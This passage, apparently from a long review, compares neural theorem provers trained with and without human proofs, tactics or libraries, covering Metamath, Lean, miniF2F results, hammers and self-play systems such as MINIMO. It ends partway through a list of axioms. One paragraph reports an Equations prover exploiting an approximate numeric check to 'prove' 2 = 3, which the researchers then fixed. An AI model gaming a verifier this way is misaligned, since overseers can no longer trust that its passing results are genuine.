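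The networks trained without human proofs were worse at both main tasks. The network that picks theorems matched the human choice 25% of the time, compared with 52% after training on all human proofs. The network that fills in missing expressions got 31% of the symbols right, compared with 82%. Even allowing for valid steps that differ from the human ones, human proofs seem to have been especially useful for learning which expressions to substitute.

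### What the runs without human proofs still contained

The prover in these runs had no human proofs to imitate, but it had a lot of other human material. MetaGen built its theorems from statements that people had written, and the prover could cite the library during the test. Two versions of MetaGen were also rewarded for producing theorems that resembled human statements. This reward seems to have mattered very little, since these versions beat the random one by only 5 and 11 theorems.

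Wang and Deng write that MetaGen chooses which theorem to apply according to how often existing proofs use each one. Without human proofs there should be nothing to count, and they don't explain in the main text or the appendix what they did instead. If they kept the real frequencies, they gave MetaGen information about which lemmas people find useful, which is a good part of what a prover would otherwise have to learn from the proofs.

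The payoff network, which estimates whether a goal is provable, raises a similar problem. According to the appendix, Wang and Deng trained it only on human proofs, for 30 rounds "in all experiments". Taken literally, that includes the experiments without human proofs. They may have left the network untrained in those runs, but given the paper's wording, 13.1% is best read as an upper estimate of what this prover could do without human proofs.

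Unlike Evariste, the prover did not learn from its own attempts to prove theorems. MetaGen also supplied only 300,000 theorems, compared with the 10 million that Wang and Deng used alongside the full set of human proofs, so more synthetic data might have narrowed the gap.

### How an untrained prover can make a legal move

Lample and colleagues started from human proofs because, they said, an untrained model would never produce a legal step. Wang and Deng's first result seems to conflict with this, since they proved 219 theorems with untrained networks. Both groups worked in Metamath, but their provers choose steps differently.

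Holophrasm's networks rank theorems that the program has already found to fit the goal, so even a random ranking puts a usable theorem first. The program also finishes some goals by itself. Evariste, by contrast, has to write each step symbol by symbol. If 100 of the roughly 37,000 theorems in set.mm fit a goal without any missing expressions, an untrained model that chose each symbol with equal probability would have about a 1 in 14 million chance of choosing one of those 100 labels and then the marker that ends the step.

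Lample and colleagues give their claim as a reason for the design but report no experiment testing it. The claim is very likely true of Evariste, but it concerns a model that writes steps as text. A short program containing hardly any mathematics can avoid much of the problem by offering only legal theorems, but it cannot supply a good middle term like (4 + 1).

### Equations, an environment with no human proofs

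The Equations environment covers equalities and inequalities between real expressions. Lample and colleagues wrote its 219 rules by hand. Some replace one expression with another, for instance √(A²) with A when A > 0. Others assert a fact, such as e^A > 0, or infer one from others, such as A ≤ C from A ≤ B and B ≤ C. To apply this last rule backward, the prover must supply B, as it must for eqtr4i.

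To prove √((eˣ)²) = eˣ, for example, the prover applies the rule for square roots and gets two goals, eˣ = eˣ and eˣ > 0, which follow immediately from the rules A = A and e^A > 0. Most proofs are much longer. Proving (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps because the prover has to move every term explicitly. The environment checks comparisons between rational numbers automatically, so it is slightly less minimal than Metamath.

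A separate program generates the training proofs. In its simpler form, it starts with a random expression and applies random rules. The theorem is that the first expression equals the last, and the applied rules are the proof. The model built by Lample and colleagues soon proved every theorem of this kind. They then gave it 160 identities from mathematics books without their proofs, such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh(x)³ − 3 cosh(x).

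The model trained only on random theorems proved at most 36% of the identities, regardless of the number of attempts. With online training on the identities, the model proved 91.3%. Its first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) had 353 steps, and it later found one with 69. The rules include the addition formula for sines but not the value of sin(π) or sin(2π), so the model had to derive these values.

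Like the 82.6% for Metamath, the 91.3% was measured on statements the model had practiced on. It can still be compared fairly with the 36%, because both models attempted the same identities about equally often. But Equations does not test much of what makes set.mm difficult. For example, it has no sets or induction, and the prover chooses among 219 rules instead of tens of thousands of theorems.

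Even in Equations, people contributed a lot. They chose the 219 rules, wrote the program that generates the random theorems, and picked the identities. Lample and colleagues also pretrain their models on mathematics papers before other training, and they mention no exception for Equations. Such papers contain many identities of this type, though in a different notation.

As in Metamath, how much the model improved with practice depended on which of its own proofs the researchers trained it on. In Lample and colleagues' smaller runs, it proved 78.1% of the identities when it learned only from the shortest proof of each goal it had solved, and 40.6% when it learned from every proof. With a method like AlphaZero's, which learns from all frequently visited goals whether or not they were solved, it proved 37.5%, barely more than with no online training.

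People also had to repair the environment. An early version checked equations between numbers approximately, and the model learned to exploit this to prove anything. To prove that 2 = 3, it applied the exponential function to both sides twice, changed the signs and applied the exponential again. Both sides were then so close to zero that the computer rounded them to 0, and the equation passed the check. Lample and colleagues fixed this by allowing only exact calculations with rational numbers.

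### Combinations that nobody has run

The three experiments that come closest to removing human proofs or text differ in almost everything else:

| | GPT-f without pretraining | Holophrasm with MetaGen, no human proofs | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proofs | about 36,000 theorems | none, except perhaps for the payoff network | none |
| Pretraining text | none | none | mathematics papers |
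| Statements written by people | set.mm | set.mm | 160 identities |
| Facts the prover may cite | set.mm | set.mm | 219 rules |
| Learns from its own proofs | no | no | yes |
| Proved | 31.58% | 12.7% to 13.1% | 91.3% |

The results are clearest for text. GPT-f could prove theorems without pretraining on it, though its success rate was 6 to 11 percentage points lower. However, all of its models trained on the full set of human proofs. Wang and Deng varied the number of human proofs, but only for a small prover with no text pretraining. No published experiment seems to vary both, so it is unclear whether a model pretrained on a lot of mathematics needs 36,000 human proofs or a few hundred. In the arithmetic experiments, 100 examples made a large difference, which suggests that such a model might need surprisingly few.

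Every Metamath prover in these tests could still cite the library, so the tests don't measure how much a prover gains from having eqtr4i or the addition lemmas ready to use. They also leave Metamath's rules and syntax unchanged.

An especially informative experiment would train a model of GPT-f's size from scratch on MetaGen's theorems, with no human proofs or text, and then train it online on the statements in set.mm, as was done with Evariste. MetaGen and online training have both existed since 2022, but nobody appears to have combined them in this way. A much smaller experiment would repeat the Equations experiment without the mathematics papers. The random theorems already teach the model to make legal steps, so it should be able to start without pretraining on text.

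## Comparisons between Metamath and systems with tactics

The most obvious drawback of doing without tactics is that proofs are longer. The usual measure is the de Bruijn factor, which is the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal text. Polu and Sutskever put it at about 10 to 20 for Metamath and 1 to 3 for Lean, Rocq and HOL Light.

### How many steps a proof takes

Arithmetic shows the difference most clearly. Polu and Sutskever wrote a program that generates Metamath proofs of random calculations, and counted the steps:

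| Digits | Addition | Division | Remainder | Exponentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 7 |
| 9 | 48 | 93 | 82 | 27 |
| 18 | 94 | 292 | 206 | 68 |

In Lean or HOL Light, a single tactic can usually prove the result of adding or dividing specific numbers. In Metamath, a proof of addition follows the schoolbook method, using the library theorems decadd for columns without a carry and decaddc for columns with one. Each application also needs proof that the parts are natural numbers, so each extra digit adds about five steps in all. Proving a division requires multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of another, and doubling the number of digits roughly triples the length of the proof.

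For ordinary theorems the difference is smaller. In the training data that Lample and colleagues extracted from human proofs, a theorem takes about 29 steps on average in Metamath and 6 in Lean. These averages cover different theorems and depend on how steps are counted. Polu and Sutskever's method gives nearly three times as many steps per Metamath theorem. The amount of reasoning in a step also varies. One tactic can perform so many inferences that a single line of Lean may correspond to thousands of Metamath steps, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out.

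### How errors add up

Each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If a prover has one try at each step and gets it right 95% of the time, it will complete a proof of 2.5 steps 88% of the time (0.95^2.5) and a proof of 20 steps 36% of the time (0.95^20). The 95% is illustrative, but the lengths are roughly those of the proofs that GPT-f found in Lean and Metamath, respectively, in the experiment described below.

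Search makes bad steps much less harmful, because a prover can recover from one by trying another. Suppose only one proposal in five is useful, but the prover makes 16 independent proposals at each goal. The chance that at least one is useful is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%, and the chance that this happens at every step of a 20-step proof is 57%. With a single proposal per step, the prover would succeed about once in 100 trillion attempts.

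The prover still has to find the useful proposals among the others within a limited search budget. GPT-f's usual limit of 128 expansions per attempt allows about six for each necessary step of a 20-step proof, and about 50 for each step of a 2.5-step proof. A proof of more than 128 steps exceeds the limit, however good the model is. A better search and a larger budget make much longer proofs possible. In the Equations environment, Lample and colleagues' prover found a 117-step proof that tan(3x)(1 − 3 tan² x) = 3 tan x − tan³ x.

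### The same prover in Metamath and Lean

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) tested how much this matters in practice in *MINIF2F*. They collected 488 problems, half for validation and half for testing, and wrote each one by hand in both Metamath and Lean. The 244 test problems include 80 from competitions (20 of them from the International Mathematical Olympiad), 130 exercises from the MATH collection, and 34 from other sources, such as school and undergraduate courses.

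They then trained one GPT-f model for each system. Both models had 700 million parameters and the same kind of pretraining on text, and both could expand 128 goals per attempt, with 16 proposals for each goal. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also ran a prover with no learned component, which tries a fixed list of 17 Lean tactics on the problem and then on any goals that result.

| | GPT-f in Metamath | GPT-f in Lean | Fixed list of Lean tactics |
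|---|---|---|---|
| Test problems, 1 attempt | 1.3% | 24.6% | 18.0% |
| Test problems, 8 attempts | 1.6% | 29.2% | |
| Validation problems, 1 attempt | 1.0% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| Validation problems, 8 attempts | 2.0% | 29.3% | |
| Average steps in the test proofs found | 20.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

(The fixed list has no entry for eight attempts because it does the same thing every time.)

GPT-f's Metamath score of 1.6% amounts to four problems, apparently all from the algebra part of MATH. In Lean, GPT-f proved about 71. The fixed list of tactics proved 44, including 23 that each took a single tactic. Those 23 are almost six times the number GPT-f proved in Metamath.

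The contrast was sharpest in number theory. Of the 60 number theory exercises from MATH, GPT-f proved 25 in Lean and none in Metamath, and the fixed list proved 18. The answer to such exercises is often a remainder or a digit, which Lean's tactic `norm_num` can calculate.

GPT-f in Lean could prove every problem that the fixed list could, so learning added about 27 problems to the 44 that tactics and a simple search already solved. That is a substantial gain, but well over half of the Lean score required no learning.

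### An inequality that needs one idea

Zheng and colleagues think that the gap is mainly due to Lean's powerful tactics. Their example is the statement that if a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. Adapted to the current version of Lean, GPT-f's proof is:

```
example (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` proves inequalities by contradiction. It assumes the opposite of the goal, here ab > 1, and looks for a way to multiply and add up the available facts until they yield something absurd. The list in square brackets gives it three more facts to work with, namely that a², b² and (a − b)² are not negative. Only the last is really necessary:

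1. Expanding (a − b)² ≥ 0 gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0.
2. Since a² + b² = 2, this means that 2 − 2ab ≥ 0.
3. The assumption ab > 1 gives 2ab − 2 > 0.
4. Adding these two inequalities gives 0 > 0, which is impossible.

The idea in this proof is to consider (a − b)², which does not occur in the statement. `nlinarith` cannot prove the inequality without the hint, so the fixed list of tactics fails on this problem. GPT-f had to come up with (a − b)² itself, much as a Metamath prover has to come up with (4 + 1) to prove that 3 + 2 = 5. At least on problems like this one, a prover with powerful tactics still has to invent such expressions before the tactics can do the remaining algebra.

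A Metamath proof can use the same idea, but it has to expand (a − b)², replace a² + b² with 2, move 2ab to the other side and divide by 2. Each step needs a library theorem, and others must show that a − b and every intermediate expression are real. GPT-f did not find such a proof.

The benchmark also includes a problem from a 2000 American school competition. The task is to show that a/b + b/a − ab = 2, given that a and b are nonzero and ab = a − b. The Lean proof takes three tactics, which clear the denominators, use the given equation and finish the algebra with `ring`. Zheng and colleagues print this proof in a table next to one in Isabelle, but the Metamath proof was too long to fit.

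### What else differed between the two runs

Unlike the Metamath model, the Lean model had tactics and had also trained on proof terms with PACT. In Han and colleagues' experiments, PACT raised the success rate on library theorems from 32.2% to 48.4%. If PACT helped in the same proportion here, the Lean score without it would have been about 19%, still 12 times the Metamath score.

Gaps in Metamath's library, set.mm, probably mattered little. Polu and Sutskever say it has the background theorems for most olympiad problems, and they used GPT-f to help formalize one from the 1972 olympiad. *REAL-Prover* (2025) observes that miniF2F problems often make little use of the theorems in mathlib, Lean's library.

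The kind of theorem in the library may have mattered more. Polu and Sutskever note that set.mm concentrates on well-known results and has few technical lemmas of the sort set as student exercises. A GPT-f model of the same size had proved 42.6% of held-out theorems from set.mm with four attempts each, so it was able to prove theorems in Metamath. The prover did worse on competition problems than on library theorems in both systems, but in Metamath its success rate fell almost to zero. Part of that drop could be due to a lack of practice at school algebra, which more training examples might have remedied.

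The average proof lengths cover only the proofs that the models found. The Metamath average of 20.3 steps comes from about four problems, presumably among the easiest. Zheng and colleagues say that even simple exercises take hundreds of steps in Metamath. If so, the ratio of 8 between the two averages understates the difference for a typical problem, and many of the problems were impossible to prove within 128 expansions.

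The runs were matched for computing power only by the number of proposals each model could make. This count excludes the search that `nlinarith` runs each time the prover calls it. That extra search takes little compute, which makes tactics attractive for proving theorems, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret as a measure of how well the model reasons.

Even so, these differences are unlikely to account for most of an 18-fold gap, and the success of the fixed list shows how much the tactics could do alone. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is very probably right. Running the same Lean model with `nlinarith`, `ring` and similar tactics switched off could confirm it, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

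### MiniF2F since 2021

In Lean, provers have now solved almost the whole benchmark. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, list the best-known results on the test problems, rising from 29.2% for GPT-f in 2021 to 41.0% for Lample and colleagues in 2022, 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025, and 99.6% (243 of 244 problems) for ByteDance's Seed-Prover in July 2025. They warn that the list is not a controlled ranking, since the systems used different versions of Lean and very different amounts of search. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, had 8,192 attempts at each problem, compared with eight for GPT-f.

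A near-perfect score is also weaker evidence about provers in general than it seems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes the original problems as close to saturation and introduces altered versions of them. Strong provers fail on some altered problems whose originals they solved.

Provers without a learned model have improved too. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) reports that `grind`, a newer Lean tactic, proves 79 of the test problems (32.4%) by itself. That is more than GPT-f proved in 2021 with eight attempts and a set of tactics to choose from. The program in *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) proves 122 (50.0%). It tries many kinds of step, recognizes when different routes lead to the same goal, and leaves the final details to mathlib's tactics. Xu does not report how much each part contributes, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better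 search and how much from better tactics.

Bakšys and colleagues took the opposite approach to Metamath. They translated miniF2F into Dafny, a programming language whose verifier turns each claim into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. If the solver succeeds, the user does not have to write any proof, which was the case for 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%). One of them is the first problem of the 1959 olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the same problem works through the Euclidean algorithm explicitly, one rewrite at a time. For problems the solver could not prove alone, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote hints that raised the total to 62.7%.

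Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with Metamath, so GPT-f's 1.6% seems to be the only published Metamath score on miniF2F. Besides the Dafny version of the benchmark, there is at least a Rocq translation, described in *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025), but neither project ran a prover in Metamath. Lample and colleagues tested their prover in both Metamath and Lean, but they used set.mm theorems for Metamath and miniF2F for Lean.

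The 2021 result shows how much tactics helped a fairly weak model. A stronger model might depend on them less, because it makes fewer mistakes per step, or it might use them better. Anyone testing this should first check the Metamath statements for errors. *ProofAug* (2025) names faulty statements in the Isabelle version of miniF2F as one possible reason provers for Isabelle have fallen behind those for Lean. The Metamath version has had far fewer users to notice its mistakes.

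### What is easier without tactics

Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath despite its long proofs because it let them build and test a prover quickly. Another advantage is that each goal can be proved separately. In Lean, applying transitivity to 3 + 2 = 5 can leave the middle term blank and produce the goals 3 + 2 = ?b and ?b = 5. Filling the blank in one goal changes the other, so a prover cannot treat them as separate problems. Lample and colleagues had to write a program that finds such connections and splits the goals only where it is safe. In their version of Metamath, the prover has to specify the middle term when it applies transitivity, so the resulting goals are always independent.

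Checking a Metamath step also takes little computation. Polu and Sutskever wrote their own Metamath checker in Python, which saved them from passing every step to an outside program and made it easy to try new ideas. A Lean tactic, by contrast, can run for a long time, and some tactics occasionally build a faulty proof term that the kernel must catch. Lample and colleagues therefore ran the kernel after every tactic. Each of their Lean provers needed 48 processor cores, so they compared search and training methods mostly in Metamath and Equations.

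Long proofs also provide more training data. Lample and colleagues extracted about a million steps from 35,000 Metamath theorems, but only 144,000 from 24,000 Lean theorems. The Metamath steps include all the routine work that a tactic would hide, so a model can learn it. But this may not be the best use of the model's capacity, since tactics already do this work reliably.

Metamath's most important advantage for an experiment on what a machine can learn is still that no hidden program does part of the proof, whereas in Lean `nlinarith` does. Dafny is at the other extreme because it produces no proof that a small checker could examine, so users have to trust the verifier and its solver.

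Explicit steps also make it easy to compare proofs. Polu and Sutskever ran GPT-f on theorems already in set.mm to find proofs that were shorter than the human ones and used no additional axioms. As far as Polu and Sutskever knew, the 23 accepted into set.mm were the first proofs from a deep learning system to be added to a formal mathematics library. One contributor preferred a new proof partly because it was "more symmetric" in its treatment of A and B.

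### Teaching a model what a tactic does

Instead of tactics, GPT-f used program-generated proofs in its training data. The program that produced the step counts above generated 300 proofs of calculations, mostly additions and divisions of nine-digit numbers. A second program generated 100 proofs of algebraic identities by starting from a trivial equation such as A = A and repeatedly rewriting it with one of nine theorems, such as the distributive law. Polu and Sutskever set each theorem's probability by hand to get formulas that looked better to them. For instance, they made the definition of the square five times as likely to be chosen as the commutative law for addition.

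These 400 proofs made up only about 1% of the training data. Polu and Sutskever then tested the models on 100 new statements of each kind:

| Model | Nine-digit additions | Nine-digit divisions | Algebraic identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, no generated proofs | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| With generated proofs | 78 | 27 | 77 |
| After two rounds of learning from its own searches | 90 | 28 | 79 |
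| 700 million parameters, no generated proofs | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| With generated proofs | 76 | 32 | 82 |
| After two rounds of learning from its own searches | 92 | 47 | 88 |

Without the generated proofs, the larger model was no better than the smaller one, so the problem was a lack of examples rather than a lack of capacity. The generated proofs also slightly raised the larger model's success rate on ordinary theorems in the validation set, from 40.3% to 42.6%. When Polu and Sutskever increased the share of generated proofs to 5%, performance on ordinary theorems fell.

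The results for addition show how accurate a model has to be over a long proof. If every step of a 48-step addition were equally difficult, a success rate of 92% would correspond to 99.8% per step. At that rate, the model should have proved about 85% of the divisions, which take 93 steps on average, but it proved only 47%. The steps in a division may be harder. The search budget is also tight, because a 93-step proof leaves only 35 of the 128 expansions for mistakes.

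This method is roundabout, because the generator can already write a correct Metamath proof for any such calculation and is effectively a tactic. Polu and Sutskever could have let the prover call it whenever a goal was pure arithmetic, and the prover would then have made no errors on those goals. Instead, they used it to produce training examples for a neural network, which learned to write such proofs less reliably. That makes sense if the purpose is to study how a model learns, which they say was their main reason for including the generated proofs.

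### Classical provers for Metamath

Carneiro and colleagues automated proof search for Metamath with an external tool called a hammer. It picks library theorems that might be relevant to a goal, passes them to automated theorem provers, and translates the resulting proof back into Metamath. Isabelle and several other proof assistants already had hammers.

Their best-known result, the 68% for provers that start with the human premises, covers only the middle part of this process. Together, the provers solved 27,436 of the 40,556 theorems, and the strongest, Zipperposition, solved 62.7% within 280 seconds. Some of the solved theorems have long proofs in set.mm. For example, the human proof that (−A) · B = −(A · B) for the extended real numbers, which include plus and minus infinity, takes 127 steps, and the prover E proved it in 30 seconds.

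A group of theorems about averages shows the limits of the method. Once they had the general lemma for any finite collection, two of the provers could show that the geometric mean of two, three or four positive numbers is at most their arithmetic mean. None could prove the general lemma.

When the provers had to manage without the human choice of premises, they did much worse. Carneiro and colleagues tested this with Vampire, another leading prover, and let it draw on everything that comes before the theorem in the library:

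| Where the premises came from | Time limit | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human proof | 60 seconds | 21,123 | 52% |
| Symbols shared with the goal | 60 seconds | 8,509 | 21% |
| Human proofs of similar theorems, best setting | 60 seconds | 12,043 | 30% |
| Human proofs of similar theorems, seven settings combined | 7 minutes | 14,787 | 36% |

Giving Vampire the right premises raised its success rate from 30% to 52% with the same amount of time. Selecting premises is therefore a large part of finding a proof in set.mm.

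The 21% result is especially relevant here because its method uses no human proofs. It chooses premises by a fixed rule that compares the symbols in the goal with those in earlier theorems. Wang and Deng's neural prover reached about 13% without human proofs, though on a different set of theorems. Vampire still relied on the human-written library, and its reasoning methods have a great deal of human knowledge built into them from decades of design.

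Translating the proofs back into Metamath was the hardest part, and it works only for a simpler version of the problems, in which "and", "implies" and equality are symbols with no built-in meaning. Prover9, an older prover, found proofs for 14,693 of these problems, or 36% of the library, when given the premises used in the human proofs. Carneiro and colleagues could translate all of these proofs into Metamath. The 68% counts every theorem for which some prover found a proof, including many whose proofs nobody has translated back.

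The complete hammer, which has to choose its own premises, proves 30% of the theorems when it tries four selections of premises in parallel for 60 seconds each. That figure appears to be the share of theorems that Vampire solves. Prover9 then has to prove each one again from the premises Vampire used, and Carneiro and colleagues do not say how often it fails.

A translated proof can become very long when the prover does not store its lemmas. Prover9's proof of mercolem6, a step in deriving all of propositional logic from a single axiom, has 674 steps, but the Metamath version has 5,660,830 lines, more than seven times the size of set.mm. Prover9 had found a useful lemma with a long proof and applied it many times with different substitutions. In Metamath, only a finished theorem can take new substitutions, and the hammer produces a single proof without separate lemmas, so it had to repeat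 the lemma's proof for each use. A person would have proved the lemma once as a named theorem and cited it. Such expansion is extremely rare, and the next-longest translated proof has 849 lines.

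## Provers that start from axioms or build their own lemmas

The Metamath provers got theorems to attempt and lemmas to cite from set.mm, but a prover that has only axioms lacks both. Most researchers have worked on one gap at a time. Some have trained provers on conjectures that the provers generate themselves, and others have written programs that generate lemmas.

### A prover that sets its own problems

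*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) came closest to axioms-only training with MINIMO, a single transformer with about 8 million parameters. It starts from random weights and is trained without any text, library or human proofs. It writes conjectures, ranks proof steps and estimates whether a goal is provable. It works in a small formal language, introduced in *Peano* (2022), whose type theory is roughly a subset of Lean's and Rocq's.

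Training consists of five rounds. In each round, the model writes 200 conjectures, searches for a proof of each using up to 1,000 expansions, and then trains on what the searches found.

Lample and colleagues started from human proofs because an untrained model would never write a legal step. MINIMO avoids this problem with a program that lists the legal continuations at every point. In arithmetic, for example, the model can begin a statement with an equals sign, which the Peano language puts first. The program then requires a natural number, so the model can choose zero, the successor function, addition or multiplication. Even random choices produce grammatical statements, such as 2 + 1 = 0. Peano also lists the possible proof steps at each goal, so the model only has to rank them.

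Most of the early conjectures are false or too hard, and the model proves only 10 to 20% of its first batch. But a failed search usually proves other statements. While looking for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0, the model may derive 2 + 1 = 3. The program then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal, deletes the irrelevant steps and adds the proof to the training data. This is called hindsight relabeling, and a single search can yield hundreds of true statements.

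The program measures the difficulty of each proof it finds by the probability the model gave to the proof's steps. It labels the least probable 10% of proofs "hard" and the most probable 50% "trivial". The model learns to write conjectures that match these labels, and in the next round the program prompts it for hard ones. As the prover improves, statements that used to be hard become trivial, so the standard keeps rising. When Poesia and colleagues switched off hindsight relabeling, the model drifted toward easy conjectures, often 0 = 0 with pointless assumptions in front.

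They ran MINIMO separately on three sets of axioms. The proofs of its own conjectures became longer in all three:

| Domain | Average steps, first round | Average steps, late in training | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Commutative groups | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |

MINIMO also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen, although it never practiced on them. The theorems came from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and from ten levels of the Natural Number Game. Only the final version of the arithmetic prover could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, where "+ 1" stands for the successor function. The proof needs induction on m, because the axioms define addition by recursion on the second number. MINIMO's inductive case took 12 steps, compared with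 7 in a human proof, and 3 of the 12 only show that an expression equals itself.

These are elementary results, and Poesia and colleagues chose game levels that need no lemmas. Still, the model learned something about proving theorems with only axioms and its own attempts to learn from, which none of the Metamath provers had done.

### What people still gave MINIMO

MINIMO closes three of the six routes for human input: the library, training proofs and pretraining text. People still chose the axioms and added hints to the axiom files on how to use them. One hint limits the search to using induction only backward, from a goal. Another limits it to using the rule that "P and Q" yields P only forward, from something already proved. A Metamath prover would have to learn such restrictions. Peano also has built-in steps for reversing an equation and for rewriting with one, whereas a Metamath proof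 has to cite a theorem to do either.

The target of "hard but provable" was a human choice too, and it has a flaw. MINIMO never stores a theorem for later use, so every proof goes back to the axioms. The easiest way to make a conjecture harder is then to make it longer. In the last round on groups, the conjecture with the longest proof was this one, where e is the identity:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

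Both sides obviously equal e, but the proof takes nine steps. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that proofs can be exponentially longer without lemmas. They point out that their method of listing every possible move would become too slow with a large library, so a growing system would also have to learn premise selection.

### Human problems, human tactics

In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) also used no human proofs, but they gave their prover, rlCoP, human-written theorems to attempt. rlCoP assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction with the given facts. It builds on leanCoP, a prover whose core fits into seven lines of code. Kaliszyk and colleagues also removed the usual rule of trying short proofs before long ones.

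Suppose we know that 0 has some property, and that if x has it, so does x + 1. We want to prove that 0 has the property. Assuming the opposite contradicts the first fact immediately, but the stripped-down prover may instead apply the second fact forever, to 1, 2, 3 and so on. It has to learn from experience to avoid such branches.

They ran several versions on 2,003 problems from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant:

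| Prover | Inferences allowed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 200,000 | 876 |
| Stripped-down version, random choices | 200,000 | 434 |
| With tree search but no learning | 200,000 | 770 |
| After 20 rounds of learning | 200,000 | 1,235 |
| Standard version | 4,000,000 | 1,034 |

The prover had practiced on these problems, but it also solved over 40% more unseen problems than a standard prover given the same number of inferences. Learned guidance makes each inference take about four times as long, but the standard prover still solved fewer problems when given 4 million inferences and roughly five times as much computing time.

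rlCoP relied on a lot of human input. Every problem came with its facts, and conventional provers had already solved each one, so rlCoP never had to attempt a false statement. Kaliszyk and colleagues also gave it hand-made features, such as the number of open goals and the size of the largest one. A later version, described in *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020), did significantly better when it learned which steps to take only from successful attempts.

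In *HOList* (2019), Bansal, Loos and colleagues at Google turned the proof assistant HOL Light into a training environment with a much richer interface. Its library covers basic calculus and the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), the group trained a prover in this environment without any human proofs. The prover outperformed a network trained only on human proofs and came close to a system that combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

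This is the best evidence from a large library that a prover can do without human proofs. But the prover still had HOL Light's tactics and human-written theorems. In Metamath, which has no such tactics, Wang and Deng's prover did much worse without human proofs than with them. Tactics may explain part of the difference, since a prover that tries powerful tactics at random will find a proof more often than one that has to supply every substitution. If so, human knowledge built into the interface can partly make up for missing human proofs.

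More recent self-play provers mostly start with a model already trained on a great deal of human text. Cowsik and colleagues list several from 2024 to 2026, including Dong and Ma's STP (2025), which alternates between conjecturing and proving much as MINIMO does. They single out MINIMO as the exception that starts from scratch. AlphaGeometry also needed no human proofs, and solved olympiad geometry problems after training only on synthetic data, but it used a solver that people had written specifically for geometry. Nobody appears to have published a larger version of MINIMO's experiment.

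### Self-play pretraining and set.mm

Cowsik and colleagues' own method, in which one model (the generator) writes short programs and another (the learner) predicts their output, involves no proofs during training. The programming language has eight basic instructions, each a single character, and every string of them runs without errors. Ten further characters abbreviate common combinations. This program prints the powers of 3, starting over from 0 whenever a value passes 255:

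```
+[.L>]
```

The plus sign puts 1 into the first memory cell, and the brackets repeat what is inside them. The dot prints the current cell, `L` puts three times the current cell's value into the next cell, and `>` moves to that next cell.

The difficult part is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that is hard to predict, but random bytes are very hard to predict and teach nothing. They settled on

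r = |⟨∇L(y), P Δθ⟩|

where ∇L(y) describes how training on the output y would change the learner, Δθ is how the learner has changed since the midpoint of training so far, and P rescales each parameter. The reward is high if the two changes lie along the same line. Output that the learner has already mastered would hardly change it, and random bytes would push it in unrelated directions, so neither earns much.

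The generator had found programs for geometric and Fibonacci sequences by round 512. Cowsik and colleagues found neither among 164 million randomly drawn programs, equivalent to about 160,000 rounds.

They then tested the learner on set.mm without any training on it. They removed the English comments but kept the formulas, labels and compressed proofs. The task was to predict the next character. With models of about one million parameters, the results were:

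| Training programs | Bits per character on set.mm |
|---|---|
| Generator with the reward above | 3.38 |
| Generator with rewards shuffled among programs | 4.39 |
| Programs drawn at random | 7.39 |
| Generator with the reward reversed | 10.52 |

A score of 3.38 bits means the learner's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely characters. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values would score 8 bits. Guessing evenly among only the characters that Metamath files use, of which there are fewer than 100, could score about 6.6 bits, so some of the improvement may come from learning which characters occur and repeating recent ones.

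More computation reduced error predictably. According to the curve Cowsik and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase removes about 26% of the remaining reducible error. A published figure they cite for training directly on mathematical data works out to 32%.

None of this measures theorem proving. Cowsik and colleagues state that the model does not have to construct or verify a proof. A model could predict the next letter of a compressed proof fairly well from local patterns and still be unable to prove that 3 + 2 = 5. But the method might give a prover a better starting point. Self-play before ordinary training helped models learn text, images and audio faster, although most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of that training. Starting GPT-f from such a model instead of an untrained one would test this directly.

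Human judgment shaped the setup, even though the training data contained no human examples. Cowsik and colleagues tuned the settings on web text and DNA, and they chose the reward after trying several at small scale. They took the ten abbreviations from patterns common in human-written programs, and the programs they print for geometric and Fibonacci sequences each use one of these abbreviations.

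### Generating theorems by condensed detachment

In *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, Wernhard (2026) asks how many of set.mm's theorems a program can find when it has only the axioms and no goal. He reports that set.mm's proof that the successor of a natural number is never zero has about 2.5 × 10²² steps when expanded all the way to the axioms, but 3,647 when each repeated part appears only once.

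The program combines proofs with condensed detachment, a rule introduced by the logician Carew Meredith in the 1950s. It is modus ponens with the substitution worked out automatically. If d proves an implication and e proves some formula, D(d, e) matches the left side of the implication with that formula, in the most general way possible, and the result is the right side. Set.mm's three axioms for "implies" and "not" are:

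- Axiom 1: x → (y → x)
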